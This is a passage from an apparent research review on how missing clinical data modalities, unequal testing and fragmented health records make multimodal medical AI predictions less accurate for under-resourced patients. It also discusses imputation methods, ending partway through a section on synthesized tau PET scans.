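Even when the equipment works and the patient is present, a clinician must decide whether to order the test. The largest US studies of these decisions compare racial groups. Race is an imperfect proxy for resources, but the two are related. In the survey that Ross and colleagues used, Medicaid paid for 37% of visits by patients from minority groups and 21% of visits by White patients.

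Clinicians ordered imaging at 49% of White patients' visits and 41% of visits by patients from minority groups. Part of the gap reflects need, because White patients were about eight years older on average and had slightly more chronic conditions, and both make imaging more likely. After adjustment, Black patients still had 22% lower odds of imaging than White patients. This gap was largest for CT (30% lower odds), smaller for X-rays (11%) and absent for ultrasound. Hispanic patients' odds were 6% lower, but this difference was not statistically significant. Ross and colleagues found no evidence that the differences changed over the 11 years.

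Their adjustment did not include the reason for the visit, which strongly affects whether a patient needs imaging. A patient with a painful wrist usually needs an X-ray, while one with a sore throat does not. If the groups came to emergency departments with different complaints, medical need could also explain some of the remaining gap.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, dealt with this by matching patients. They studied visits by Black and White adults to the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals, one in Boston (2011 to 2019) and one in Ann Arbor, Michigan (2015 to 2022). They paired each Black patient's visit with a visit to the same hospital by a White patient of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score (the nurse's rating of how urgent the case is). They excluded visits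 with no match, which left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan.

| Test | White patients tested, Boston | Black patients tested, Boston | Gap in Boston (points) | Gap in Michigan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

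Three more tests showed no gap that was significant at both hospitals. At the Boston hospital, the gap in blood counts was 9.1 percentage points before matching. Comparing similar patients removed about four-fifths of it, leaving 17 fewer blood counts per 1,000 visits for Black patients. But clinicians ordered tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, more often for Black patients. These results support a modest version of the second premise, in which the size and even the direction of the gap depend on the test.

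Matching could also hide part of a real difference. If nurses rate Black patients as less urgent than equally ill White patients, matching on the triage score pairs sicker Black patients with healthier White ones. Chang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the score and got similar results. They could not examine why clinicians ordered each test, and the matched visits included only 19% of White patients' visits in Boston.

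A patient without a blood count may still have other laboratory results, so the whole modality is not always missing. But blood counts and metabolic panels were by far the most common of the tests studied, so a patient with neither probably has few other results. The gap between the groups in how often all laboratory results are missing is therefore probably similar, around two points. Many training sets may also contain this gap, because the Boston visits come from MIMIC-IV, which researchers used to develop several of the fusion models described above.

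### Need, overtesting and illness

*Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues, 2024) used records of 3,683,055 hospital encounters in Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and North Carolina from 2016 to 2018. The study included adults whose final diagnosis was only a symptom (nausea or vomiting, abdominal pain, chest pain or fainting) and measured whether each patient had a related test, such as a chest CT or a stress test for chest pain.

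Hospitals may record a symptom as the main diagnosis only if they find no more specific cause, so a test in these patients probably found nothing. The researchers treat a high rate of such tests as a sign of overtesting. They compared patients within the same hospital and adjusted for insurance and the average income of the patient's postal area.

| Setting | Encounters | Patients who had a related test | Odds of a test for Black patients, relative to White patients |
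|---|---|---|---|
| Sent home from the emergency department | 2,969,974 | 32.3% | 0.74 |
| Kept for observation | 618,973 | 62.5% | 0.92 |
| Admitted as inpatients | 94,108 | 65.7% | 1.00 |

Among patients sent home, an odds ratio of 0.74 means that if 35% of White patients had a test, about 28% of similar Black patients would. Missing equipment cannot explain this gap, because the comparison is between patients at the same hospital. When Ellenbogen and colleagues also compared patients across hospitals, the gap grew only slightly, so most of it arose within hospitals. Differences in insurance cannot fully explain it either, because the odds ratio was 0.72 among patients under 65 who were all on Medicaid. Among patients aged 65 or over, all on Medicare, the gap was much smaller, with an odds ratio of 0.93. Hispanic patients sent home had the same odds of being tested as White patients.

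One objection to the second premise is that these differences may reflect overtesting of White patients rather than undertesting of Black patients. Ellenbogen and colleagues consider this likely because the tests apparently found nothing, but they also warn that fewer tests could mean more missed diagnoses among Black patients. Their data cannot distinguish the two explanations, because a patient with an undetected blood clot would also go home with a diagnosis of chest pain.

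The objection doesn't refute the second premise, which is about how often data are missing, whether or not the tests were needed. A model developed on patients who had a chest CT is built to take one as input for every patient, including those who didn't need the scan. But the objection weakens the step from missing data to harm, since a test that would have shown nothing may add little to a prediction.

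The absence of a gap among inpatients matters more for this field, because many of its models make predictions about patients in intensive care. If clinicians order the same tests for everyone after admission, unequal ordering would mostly affect models for emergency departments and clinics. This seems a fair limit on the premise, but inpatients are a selected group. In these data, hospitals kept 17.6% of Black patients for observation or admission, compared with 20.9% of White patients. If Black patients had to be sicker to be admitted, equal testing rates among inpatients would hide unequal care. Chang and colleagues found a similar difference among matched patients in Boston, with 35.0% of Black patients and 37.7% of White patients admitted.

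Another objection is that under-resourced patients could have fuller records than others if they are sicker on average, because sicker patients often have more data. Rusanov and colleagues found this in anaesthesia records. In the survey by Ross and colleagues, each additional chronic condition raised the odds of imaging by 12%.

Differences in how ill patients are can make a simple comparison of testing rates overstate or understate a disparity. In the Boston data, White patients were older and nurses rated them as more urgent, so the unadjusted gap exaggerated the difference in testing between similar patients. Where poor patients reach hospital late and very ill, the unadjusted gap understates the difference. Ruge and colleagues cite a study of nearly 3,000 Brazilian patients with metastatic lung cancer, of whom only 10.2% could still carry on normal activity with few symptoms when they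 reached a cancer service. Such patients might have as many tests as wealthier patients who came earlier, but fewer than their condition called for.

### Results in another system's records

A model can lack the results of a test that a patient has had. Many US patients receive care from several providers whose electronic systems are not connected, so each system contains only part of the patient's history. This probably explains why vaccinations were missing from the provider's records in the COVID-19 study by Zhou and colleagues. A chest X-ray taken at another hospital would be missing in the same way, though the patient may remember what the doctor said about it.

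Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model*, measured how much of patients' care one record system captures by comparing it with insurance claims, which list every visit the insurer paid for. For each patient, they calculated the share of outpatient visits in the claims that also appeared in the record system, did the same for hospital stays, and averaged the two. If the system recorded 3 of a patient's 10 outpatient visits and 1 of 2 hospital stays, the score would be (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 40%. For a patient with only outpatient visits or only hospital stays, the score is the ratio for that kind.

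The researchers applied the score to 8,826 adults on Medicaid in Florida and 14,567 adults with commercial insurance in Louisiana, and checked whether the record system alone correctly identified 42 chronic conditions and common drugs. Patients with lower scores had more errors, typically a condition that appeared in the claims but not in the record. Above a score of about 30%, the record system alone was close enough to the combined record and claims data for the researchers' purposes.

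A threshold of 30% of visits captured is too lenient for deciding whether a modality is present. Doctors are likely to record diabetes at many visits, so a system that captures a third of them will often include the diagnosis. But an X-ray from a single visit appears only if the system captured that visit.

Lee and colleagues attribute fragmented records partly to social circumstances that influence where people seek care. They also trained a model to identify patients with fairly complete records, so that researchers could restrict their studies to them. The model had an AUROC of 0.77 and was initially biased against Hispanic patients. The team was most concerned about the model rejecting patients whose records were good enough, which would exclude them from research. A correction substantially reduced the bias, which would otherwise have made this data-quality step another form of complete-case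 selection.

The study provides good evidence that fragmentation creates errors, but weaker evidence about which patients it harms most, because every patient in the study had at least a year of insurance and at least one visit in the record system. The method cannot include people without insurance, since their care creates no claims.

Missing notes are harder to count than missing tests, because a note may exist only on paper, where a program can't read it. The Queen Elizabeth Central Hospital in Blantyre, Malawi, had no electronic medical records when Chetcuti and Chilungulo reviewed its use of a low-field MRI scanner. A model that needed clinical text would have had no text for any patient there, even those whose doctors had written careful notes.

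The paper records were also incomplete. Between March 2022 and October 2024, the children's departments requested 43 scans and the hospital completed 31. Six of those 31 request forms did not give the child's age, and three did not name the department. The reviewers found no written explanation for the 12 children who had no scan, even after asking the clinical teams. They suggest that some of these children may have died before being scanned, because families often reach the hospital very late, and that other families may have left for economic reasons or chosen traditional medicine. The records would show the same gap whether a child had died or the family could not afford to stay, and nobody at the hospital could say which had happened.

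## How missing inputs become unequal predictions

The third premise, that the losses from missing modalities are greater for under-resourced patients, doesn't follow automatically from the first two. Some of these patients, for example, reach hospital so ill that a model could recognise their disease without the missing test.

### No prediction, missed cases and low risk scores

A missing modality can harm a patient in three ways, and each needs its own measurement.

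A patient with a missing input may get no prediction, which lowers coverage. The effect depends on how the hospital uses the prediction. A missing score may change little if a doctor was going to examine the patient anyway, but if the program uses scores to list patients for a nurse to call, a patient without one never appears on the list.

The patient may instead get a score that fails to flag their disease. Across a group of patients, this harm appears as lower sensitivity.

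Finally, the risk scores may be too low, as when 30 of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 0.12 turn out to have the disease. This also lowers sensitivity at a fixed threshold, but it is easier to correct. If a model halves every risk score for patients without an X-ray, the hospital can find the missed cases by halving the threshold for those patients. Lowering the threshold would also flag many healthy people if the model could no longer tell cases from non-cases.

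Low scores matter most when patients compete for a scarce resource. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) describes a program that decides which emergency patients get a bed first, partly from their past diagnoses. If a patient's heart failure is recorded only at another hospital, the program treats them as if they never had it and moves them down the queue.

Incomplete records can make patients look much healthier than they are. In *Investigating Primary Care Indications to Improve the Quality of Electronic Health Record*, 55.9% of diabetes patients with a primary care doctor in the health system had obesity on record, compared with 20.6% of those without one. Earlier research found obesity in 49.1% of diabetes patients with well-documented histories, so many of the patients without a doctor in the system probably had unrecorded obesity.

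It also matters whether staff can notice an error. *Loud or Silent?* (Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) studies models that use an ECG and a heart ultrasound to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A value of 40% or less indicates one type of heart failure. If removing the ultrasound moves a patient to the wrong side of 40%, the paper calls the error loud when the estimate is close to 40%, because a careful doctor might check it, and silent when it is far away. For a patient whose true value is 35%, an estimate of 42% might prompt a second look, but an estimate of 58% would not.

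Removing the ultrasound nearly doubled the average error on a test set of 245. Bui and colleagues have measured silent errors only on artificial data, where about 31% of the wrong decisions caused by removing the ultrasound were silent. They plan to compare errors by sex, age and race, but those categories don't indicate whether a patient's clinic has an ultrasound machine.

### The size of the gap

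Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people with a disease, and 90% of group A but only 50% of group B have every modality. A model detects 80% of cases when the data are complete and 60% when a modality is missing. It therefore detects 780 cases in group A (900 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.6) and 700 in group B (500 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.6).

The gap of 8 percentage points is the difference in completeness multiplied by the loss of sensitivity, (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.08. If either factor is zero, there is no gap. The table shows how the gap changes with the model's design.

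| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores every patient | 78% | 70% | 8 |
| Model refuses patients with a missing modality | 72% | 40% | 32 |
| Remedy raises sensitivity without the modality from 60% to 70% | 79% | 75% | 4 |
| Better model raises sensitivity with complete data from 80% to 85% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 10 |

Refusing to make predictions for patients with incomplete data quadruples the gap, because the model then detects none of their cases. A remedy that recovers half of the loss also halves the gap, and it helps group B five times as much as group A. In the last row, an improvement that works only on complete data helps both groups but widens the gap between them, so progress on benchmarks with complete data could increase inequality without making anyone's predictions worse.

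The formula also implies that missing modalities should cause much larger gaps between well-equipped and poorly equipped health systems than between groups of patients in the same hospital. In the matched emergency visits that Chang and colleagues studied, the rates of blood count testing for Black and White patients differed by about two percentage points. With a 20-point loss of sensitivity, that would produce a gap of 0.4 points, or four cases in every 1,000. The rates of blood-vessel imaging for children with stroke in Australia and in South America differed by 39 points, and the same loss would produce a gap of almost 8 points.

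These calculations assume that the completeness figures describe people with the disease, who may get more tests than the rest of their group. They also assume that both groups lack the same modality and that the hospital uses the same threshold for everyone. The refusal row counts only cases that the model detects, although doctors would find some of the others themselves.

The main assumption is that cases are equally hard to detect in both groups. If sensitivity were 5 points lower for group B, whatever data its patients had, the group's overall sensitivity would be 65% and the gap would be 13 points. Giving every patient every test would remove 8 of those points and leave 5. If group B's patients came to hospital later, with more advanced and obvious disease, sensitivity for the group might instead be 5 points higher, and the gap would shrink to 3.

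Missing data can itself make group B's cases harder to detect. If the groups are equally large and the developer trains only on patients with complete data, group B makes up 50 of every 140 training patients, or 36%. Cross and colleagues cite a study of models that predicted death in the MIMIC-III intensive-care records, in which unequal numbers of patients from different racial groups led to sensitivity as low as 25%.

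### Patients who delay care or cannot afford it

Few studies directly record whether patients had trouble getting care. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) uses data from All of Us, a US government research programme that links volunteers' survey answers to their electronic health records. Its sample is the 134,513 participants who had linked records and had answered questions about their access to care over the previous 12 months.

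Zink and colleagues classed participants as having cost-constrained care if they reported trouble affording it, and delayed care if they had put it off, for example because of transport, childcare or work. Everyone else had standard care. Of all participants, 42.9% had trouble affording care and 34.6% had delayed it, with some people in both groups. People in these two low-access groups were more often young, female, Black or Hispanic. This definition of low access is close to this report's definition of under-resourced patients, though it also includes some people who delayed care because they were nervous about it.

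The researchers then checked whether 37 conditions that participants reported in the survey also appeared in their health records. For 29 of them, the diagnosis was missing from the record significantly more often in the low-access groups. Among participants who reported high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with low access and 41% of those with standard care. For depression, it was missing for 64% of those with low access and 60% of those with standard care. On average, the records lacked 2.0 diagnoses per low-access participant and 1.7 per participant with standard care.

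Part of that last difference arises because low-access participants reported more illness, so more diagnoses could be missing from their records. When Zink and colleagues adjusted for which condition a participant had reported, low access reduced the chance of finding it in the record by only about 1 percentage point, or 2 points if they searched only the previous year. Poor recording affected everyone. The programme receives records only from participating providers, and *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* describes care spread over several providers as a known source of gaps, so some of the missing diagnoses are probably in other providers' records.

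To test whether these gaps affect predictions, the researchers trained a model to predict who would get a first recorded diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within two years. The model used diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, procedure and medication counts, and basic personal details from the previous two years. The sample contained 52,046 participants with no such diagnosis on record, of whom 0.6% (about 310) later received one.

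The model detected 66.4% of new diabetes cases among participants with standard care, 58.2% among those with cost-constrained care and 57.0% among those who had delayed care. Its AUROC, 0.754 overall, did not differ significantly between the groups. If a model ranks patients about equally well in each group but flags fewer cases in one, it probably gives that group lower scores. Missing diagnoses could cause this, but so could age, because low-access participants were younger and models usually give younger people a lower risk of diabetes.

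Zink and colleagues then gave the model the conditions that participants had reported in the survey. Sensitivity in the cost-constrained group rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, and the gaps between the groups shrank greatly or disappeared. Adding only a flag for standard care made little difference. The gain from self-reports is better evidence for the third premise than the original gap, because it comes from comparing the same people with and without the extra data, so age cannot explain it. However, the researchers had excluded only people whose records already showed type 2 diabetes. Some participants may have known they had it and said so in the survey, in which case the model was predicting that a diagnosis they already had would be added to their records.

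The published intervals also make the results look more certain than they are. They extend less than a point on either side, roughly what the standard formula gives using every participant in a group, but sensitivity depends only on the people who developed diabetes. If about a third of the 310 cases were in the delayed-care group, its interval would extend about 9 points on either side, and the 9.4-point gap could be chance.

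This study concerns incomplete records, because every participant had a health record and no modality was entirely missing. It supports the claim that worse access can mean worse data and lower sensitivity, but it doesn't measure what happens when a clinic has no scanner. The survey comes closest to a missing modality, since most clinics don't have one and adding it reduced the gap.

### Hiding modalities at random

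In *The Multimodal Paradox*, researchers hid whole modalities at prediction and compared the results for White and non-White patients and for women and men. They used two sets of emergency records. One model predicted hospital admission, and the other predicted the need for intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers hid each modality at random with the same probability for every patient, so every group lost data at the same rate.

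Because modalities are equally absent across groups in this experiment, the gap could widen only if losing a modality lowered sensitivity more in one group than in another. The concern about under-resourced patients is mostly that more of their data is missing, which the experiment does not test. The groups are also coarse. "Non-White" combines patients with very different circumstances, and neither comparison uses income, insurance or location.

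The researchers report that performance and fairness both declined when even one or two modalities were missing, but they give the results only as plotted lines. The fairness finding is also hard to interpret. They plot the share of each group that the model flags and the model's sensitivity in each group, and on the intensive-care data they describe a rise in both as better fairness. By that standard, fairness declines whenever a model flags fewer people in every group, even if the gap between groups stays the same.

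Their single-modality tests are more informative because they give the sensitivity for each group. A model that used only vital signs to predict intensive care found 69.4% of the cases among White patients and 56.5% among non-White patients. On the hospital-admission data, a vital-signs model found 64.0% and 63.0%, respectively. A clinic that has only vital signs could therefore face a large racial gap in sensitivity on one task and almost none on another.

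Equal sensitivity across groups doesn't guarantee a useful model either. The model that used only chest X-rays to predict admission found almost 100% of the cases in every group because it flagged nearly everyone. Its AUROC was 0.51, about chance level.

### Gaps when nothing is missing

Unequal predictions can also arise when every patient has every modality. In their CareBench comparison of fusion models, Yin and colleagues used the 7,149 intensive-care stays that had an X-ray and measured, for each score, the gap between the racial groups with the best and worst results. Every fusion model had a larger gap in AUPRC than the Transformer that used only the health record. Four of them (DrFuse, ShaSpec, SMIL and InfoReg) also had larger gaps in sensitivity, false positives and calibration. InfoReg was among the most accurate models in the benchmark, so higher accuracy did not bring smaller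 gaps.

Across nearly all the models, sensitivity differed more between racial groups than the false alarm rate did, so the models missed a larger share of cases in some groups. The difference between the best and worst groups is an unstable measure because a small group can have an extreme score by chance. AUPRC is also higher in groups where a condition is more common, but that cannot explain why fusion models had larger gaps than the Transformer, since all of them predicted the same conditions for the same patients.

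By contrast, *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (2025) found that adding modalities did not make fairness worse, although its models predicted death less accurately for Hispanic patients and length of stay less accurately for Asian patients. It compared groups using AUROC, not AUPRC. The effect of fusion on racial gaps remains uncertain, and the gaps that exist with complete data cannot be due to missing modalities.

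Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model generally performs unequally across groups whose data differ. This supports the objection that unequal results have other causes. In the next table, each group has 200 patients, and the model predicts every patient's risk exactly and flags anyone with a risk of 0.5 or more.

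| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and their risks | 100 at 0.8, 100 at 0.1 | 100 at 0.6, 100 at 0.3 |
| Cases | 80 + 10 = 90 | 60 + 30 = 90 |
| Cases flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 67% |
| False alarms | 20 | 40 |

The model makes no avoidable error, and the disease is equally common in both groups. Its sensitivity is still 22 points lower in group B, where fewer patients have a clearly high or low risk.

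These figures could describe two groups with different illnesses, or the same kind of patients with and without an X-ray. Suppose an X-ray separates 200 patients into 100 with a risk of 0.8 and 100 with a risk of 0.1, while the health record can only sort them roughly. If the record's higher-risk half contains 71 of the patients at 0.8 and 29 of those at 0.1, its average risk is about 0.6, and the other half averages about 0.3. The entire gap would then be due to information loss. A hospital that knew only the two sensitivities could not tell which explanation was right.

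The type of harm also depends on the threshold. If the hospital flagged everyone with a risk of 0.25 or more, sensitivity would stay at 89% in group A and rise to 100% in group B, but group B would have 110 false alarms, compared with 20 in group A. Patients with missing tests could then face too many alarms and unnecessary treatment instead of missed disease.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighting patients so that the groups match on a characteristic such as age, then comparing performance again. If the performance gap disappears, the difference in age explains it. Researchers could also weight patients by which inputs they have available. The part of the gap that disappeared would be an estimate of how much unequal availability contributes, provided that patients with the same available inputs were otherwise similar.

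Pfohl and colleagues warn that subgroup comparisons can mislead if how patients entered the dataset is related to the outcome. CareBench measured racial gaps among stays in which a doctor ordered an X-ray. If the threshold for ordering one differed between groups, the patients being compared differ in ways that can't be seen from the scores.

### Diagnoses that nobody made

All these comparisons require knowing which patients truly had the disease, and that information often comes from the same tests that under-resourced patients lack. Many developers define an outcome such as sepsis from laboratory results and count untested patients as not having the disease. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) use "disparate censorship" to mean a difference in testing rates between groups, and call a group undertested if its members get fewer tests than others with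 the same risk.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, including 100 true cases. Doctors test 90 of the cases in group A and 60 in group B, and the untested cases enter the dataset as healthy. Suppose also that a model trained on this dataset flags 80% of the recorded cases but only 40% of the unrecorded ones, which it learned to treat as healthy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
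| Cases on record | 90 | 60 |
| Recorded cases flagged | 72 | 48 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 80% | 80% |
| Unrecorded cases flagged | 4 | 16 |
| True sensitivity | 76% | 64% |

The true gap is 12 points, but the records show none. The 20 unrecorded cases that the model correctly flags count as false alarms. Missing records also distort calibration. A model that learned each group's recorded rate would match the records perfectly, but it would give an average risk of 9% in group A and 6% in group B when the true risk is 10% in both.

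Undertesting one group of patients does not always create a performance gap between groups. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens prove that a model performs equally well in two groups if they have the same mix of characteristics and the same characteristics carry the same risk. The model's inputs don't distinguish the groups, so the error from undertesting affects both equally. The three also prove, under simplifying assumptions about how doctors choose whom to test, that undertesting the lower-risk group leaves no gap in how well the model ranks patients. And if the untested patients don't have the disease, labeling them negative is correct.

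When modalities are missing, patient groups rarely have the same mix of characteristics. Under-resourced patients have different patterns of available data, so the groups differ in how often an X-ray is missing. A model can learn that patients without an X-ray seldom have the disease, when nobody looked for it. If doctors then rely on the model's low scores, they order even fewer tests for these patients, and the next set of training data contains even fewer of their cases.

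The direction of the error depends on the test. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model could underestimate Black patients' risk of serious infection because these patients had fewer blood cultures. Records of heart damage might be more complete for Black patients, who had more troponin tests. The researchers note that measuring the resulting gaps in model performance requires knowing the true diagnoses.

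The diabetes results from All of Us have the same weakness, because a case counted only if it appeared in the health record. In *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data*, a health system's records identified only 65.8% of the type 2 diabetes patients who appeared in claims to Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Participants who delayed care had fewer chances to be diagnosed, so undiagnosed diabetes may have been more common among them. The true sensitivity gap could be larger or smaller than the gap Zink and colleagues measured, depending on how many of the undiagnosed people the model flagged.

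Removing a modality in an experiment doesn't solve this problem. Bui and colleagues take the correct ejection fraction from the ultrasound scans, so their test set cannot include anyone whose heart failure went unrecorded because the clinic had no ultrasound machine.

Death in hospital is a safer outcome for comparing groups than diagnosis codes, because hospitals record it whether or not the patient had any tests. CareBench's racial gaps are in identifying conditions, which Yin and colleagues took from diagnosis codes. A patient with undiagnosed heart failure therefore counts as not having it, and a model that recognised the disease would get a lower score for doing so.

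## Filling in the missing modality

The most direct remedy for a missing modality is imputation, which replaces the absent data with an estimate so that a model designed for complete inputs can still run. This immediately extends coverage to patients with incomplete data, so a man with a fever gets a risk score even if nobody took his X-ray. How much a doctor should trust that score depends on the data used to make the estimate.

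### From a constant to an estimate

The simplest methods fill in the same constant for every patient, such as zeros or the average. A model can also learn the constant during training. Hou, Moraros and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Medical Multimodal AI*, did this with data from 1,679 patients with colorectal cancer at four centres. Their learned constant raised the C-index by 10.1 points over zeros, on a scale of 0 to 100. A constant contains no information about an individual patient except that the modality is absent, so most of that gain must come from removing the mismatch loss that the zeros had caused.

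Some developers instead fill in a group average, so a woman without a blood result gets the average for women. Others add a flag, an extra input that is 1 when the modality is absent and 0 otherwise. In a logistic regression trained on incomplete data, the flag makes the choice of constant irrelevant. Suppose the X-ray score has a weight of 1. Filling the slot with 0 and giving the flag a weight of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the patient's total, and so does filling it with 1.5 and giving the flag a weight of −0.7. Training adjusts the flag's weight to suit the constant. A complete-input model cannot benefit from the flag, because it was 0 for every patient in the training data. A model that uses the flag is exposed to missingness shift.

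More elaborate methods estimate a different value for each patient. Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) starts by filling every gap with the variable's median. It then predicts each variable in turn from all the others, adds random variation, and repeats the cycle until the values settle. Jeanselme and colleagues ran ten cycles to complete their laboratory data, repeated the process ten times, trained a model on each completed dataset, and averaged the ten predictions. Averaging accounts for the uncertainty about each missing value.

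MICE suits a few dozen laboratory results but not the many thousands of pixels in an X-ray. When a whole modality is missing, developers often estimate its representation, the short list of numbers that the model's encoder would have produced from it. *M3Care* (2022) compares patients within each modality they have, using a similarity measure learned for the prediction task, and combines the X-ray representations of the closest matches, weighted by similarity. If two matches have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and their X-ray representations begin with 0.8 and 0.4, the new patient's begins with 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The model then learns how much importance to give this estimate relative to the patient's own data. Liang and colleagues instead estimate the representation from the patient's own remaining modalities.

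*Amplifying Prominent Representations in Multimodal Learning via Variational Dirichlet Process* (2025) samples the missing representation from a learned probability distribution instead of borrowing from particular patients. The method assumes that data are missing at random. The paper applies it to 25,071 intensive-care stays, of which 5,931 have a matching X-ray, so about three-quarters of the X-ray representations would be estimates.

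### What an estimate can recover

A synthetic X-ray computed from a patient's health record contains no information about the patient that the record lacks, however realistic it looks. The patient's true risk of an outcome given both the record and the synthetic X-ray is therefore the same as the risk given the record alone. This follows from the data processing inequality, which *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies to synthetic training data. The paper points out that random numbers inside a generator don't add information either, because they are unrelated to the source being modelled.

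Filling in a missing value can still remove mismatch loss. In the earlier example of two measurements with a correlation of 0.8, setting the missing x₂ to 0 gave a mean squared error of 1, while refitting the model to x₁ gave 0.36. If the developer instead keeps the original model, which predicts x₁ + x₂, and fills in x₂ with its best estimate, 0.8x₁, the prediction becomes 1.8x₁. This is the same as the refitted model's prediction, so the error is also 0.36, and imputation has removed all the mismatch loss but none of the information loss.

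Filling in can also help by drawing on other patients who had both measurements, as with the number 0.8. A hospital might have recorded the outcome for only a few hundred patients, too few to learn how a record relates to an X-ray. A developer could learn that relationship from an archive elsewhere with many thousands of paired records and X-rays, even if it lacked the outcome.

Borrowing a relationship is risky if it differs where the patient is. Suppose the correlation is only 0.3 at a particular clinic.

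| Mean squared error | Correlation at the clinic is 0.8 | Correlation at the clinic is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fill x₂ with 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fill x₂ with 0.8x₁ | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Best possible without x₂ | 0.36 | 0.91 |

At this clinic, the tailored estimate is worse than a zero.

Getting new information about a patient requires a new measurement, though not necessarily the missing test. *Language-Enhanced Generative Modeling for Amyloid PET Synthesis from MRI and Blood Biomarkers* (2025) generates a brain scan that normally requires a radioactive tracer, and reports that adding blood tests to the MRI input improved the synthetic scan. The blood tests can reduce information loss because they measure something the MRI does not.

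### Gaps in an ECG and missing leads

An estimate of missing data is most reliable when it draws on closely related data from the same patient. Zheng and colleagues tested this on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ECGs. Each ECG has twelve leads, which record the heart's electrical activity from different angles. They either removed whole leads or blanked out stretches of each lead, then filled the gaps with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic signal by removing a little noise at a time. Their model did this in 50 steps, each guided by the parts of the lead that were present.

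Zheng and colleagues trained three classifiers on the filled-in ECGs and compared them with the same classifiers trained on ECGs with zeros in the gaps. The table shows how much filling in the gaps changed AUROC.

| Classifier | 20% of leads removed | 50% of leads removed | 20% of each lead blanked out | 50% of each lead blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | −0.006 | −0.007 | +0.004 | +0.014 |
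| Flex-MoE | −0.007 | −0.028 | +0.024 | +0.038 |
| ShaSpec | −0.008 | −0.021 | +0.004 | +0.001 |

Filling in missing data helped all the classifiers when part of each lead remained, but harmed them all when whole leads were missing. In the worst case, Flex-MoE's F1 score fell by 0.120.

The diffusion model's design explains much of this difference. It processed each lead separately, without using the other eleven. When a lead had a gap, the model could continue that lead's rhythm and shape. When the whole lead was missing, it had no patient data to work from and could only produce a plausible heartbeat. The classifiers trained on zeros had probably learned to ignore an empty lead, but a realistic invented one is harder to ignore.

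The experiment therefore does not test estimating one modality from another. Four of the twelve leads in a standard ECG are arithmetic combinations of two others, so a method that used all the leads could restore some missing ones exactly. The experiment does show that a method that repairs gaps well can do harm when a developer applies it to a missing modality.

### Generating a tau scan from another scan

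Generating a complete scan is the most ambitious kind of imputation. *Utility of Deep Learning to Address Missing Modalities*, a systematic review discussed below, describes the usual design, a generative adversarial network. A generator produces the missing image from the available ones, and a discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training the two against each other makes the generated images more realistic.

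A study of Alzheimer's disease used a simpler design. Tau is a protein that forms tangles in the brain in this disease. A PET scan with a special tracer shows where tau has accumulated, but few patients can get one. Lee, Burkett and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing images of tau pathology from cross-modal neuroimaging using deep learning*, tried to generate the tau scan from each of three more common scans. These were FDG-PET, which shows how much sugar each part of the brain uses, amyloid PET, which shows another protein involved in the disease, and MRI. They worked as follows:

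1. They collected 1,505 sets of scans from 1,192 participants in studies at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Every participant had all four kinds, and about 62% had no cognitive impairment.
2. They aligned each participant's PET scans with the MRI, then adjusted all the scans to fit a standard brain, so that a given position refers to the same place in everyone.
3. They trimmed and padded each scan to a cube of 128 × 128 × 128 points, about 2.1 million values.
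4. They trained a separate network for each input scan. The network, a U-Net, condenses the image in four stages and expands it again in four more. Direct links between matching stages preserve fine detail that the condensing would lose.
5. During training, the program compared the generated tau scan with the real one at every point and adjusted the network to reduce the average squared difference.
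6. They tested each network on participants it had not trained on, in five rounds with different test groups.

The fifth step has a side effect, because the output with the lowest average squared error is the average of all the real scans that could accompany the input. If half of the people with a certain FDG-PET scan have a tau level of 1.2 in some region and half have 2.0, the network should generate 1.6, a level that none of them has.

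The main measure was the tau level in a group of brain regions that Alzheimer's disease typically affects. Levels generated from FDG-PET had a correlation of 0.79 with real levels and an average error of 8.2%, while those generated from MRI had a correlation of 0.62 and an average error of 10.2%. Amyloid PET gave results between the two, and combining FDG-PET with a second scan did not improve on FDG-PET alone.

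Lee and colleagues then applied the networks, without further training, to 288 sets of scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a multi-site study. The FDG-PET network's accuracy fell slightly but significantly. The MRI network failed, with a correlation below 0.2 in most brain regions. The researchers could not test the amyloid network on ADNI data because ADNI used different tracers.

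#### Why the synthetic scan helped

The researchers also tested how well the generated scans identified participants with abnormal tau levels, comparing each with a simple measurement from its source scan, such as average sugar use in the relevant regions. Scans generated from FDG-PET did better than that measurement at three of four thresholds for abnormal tau. Scans generated from MRI or amyloid PET gave no significant improvement.

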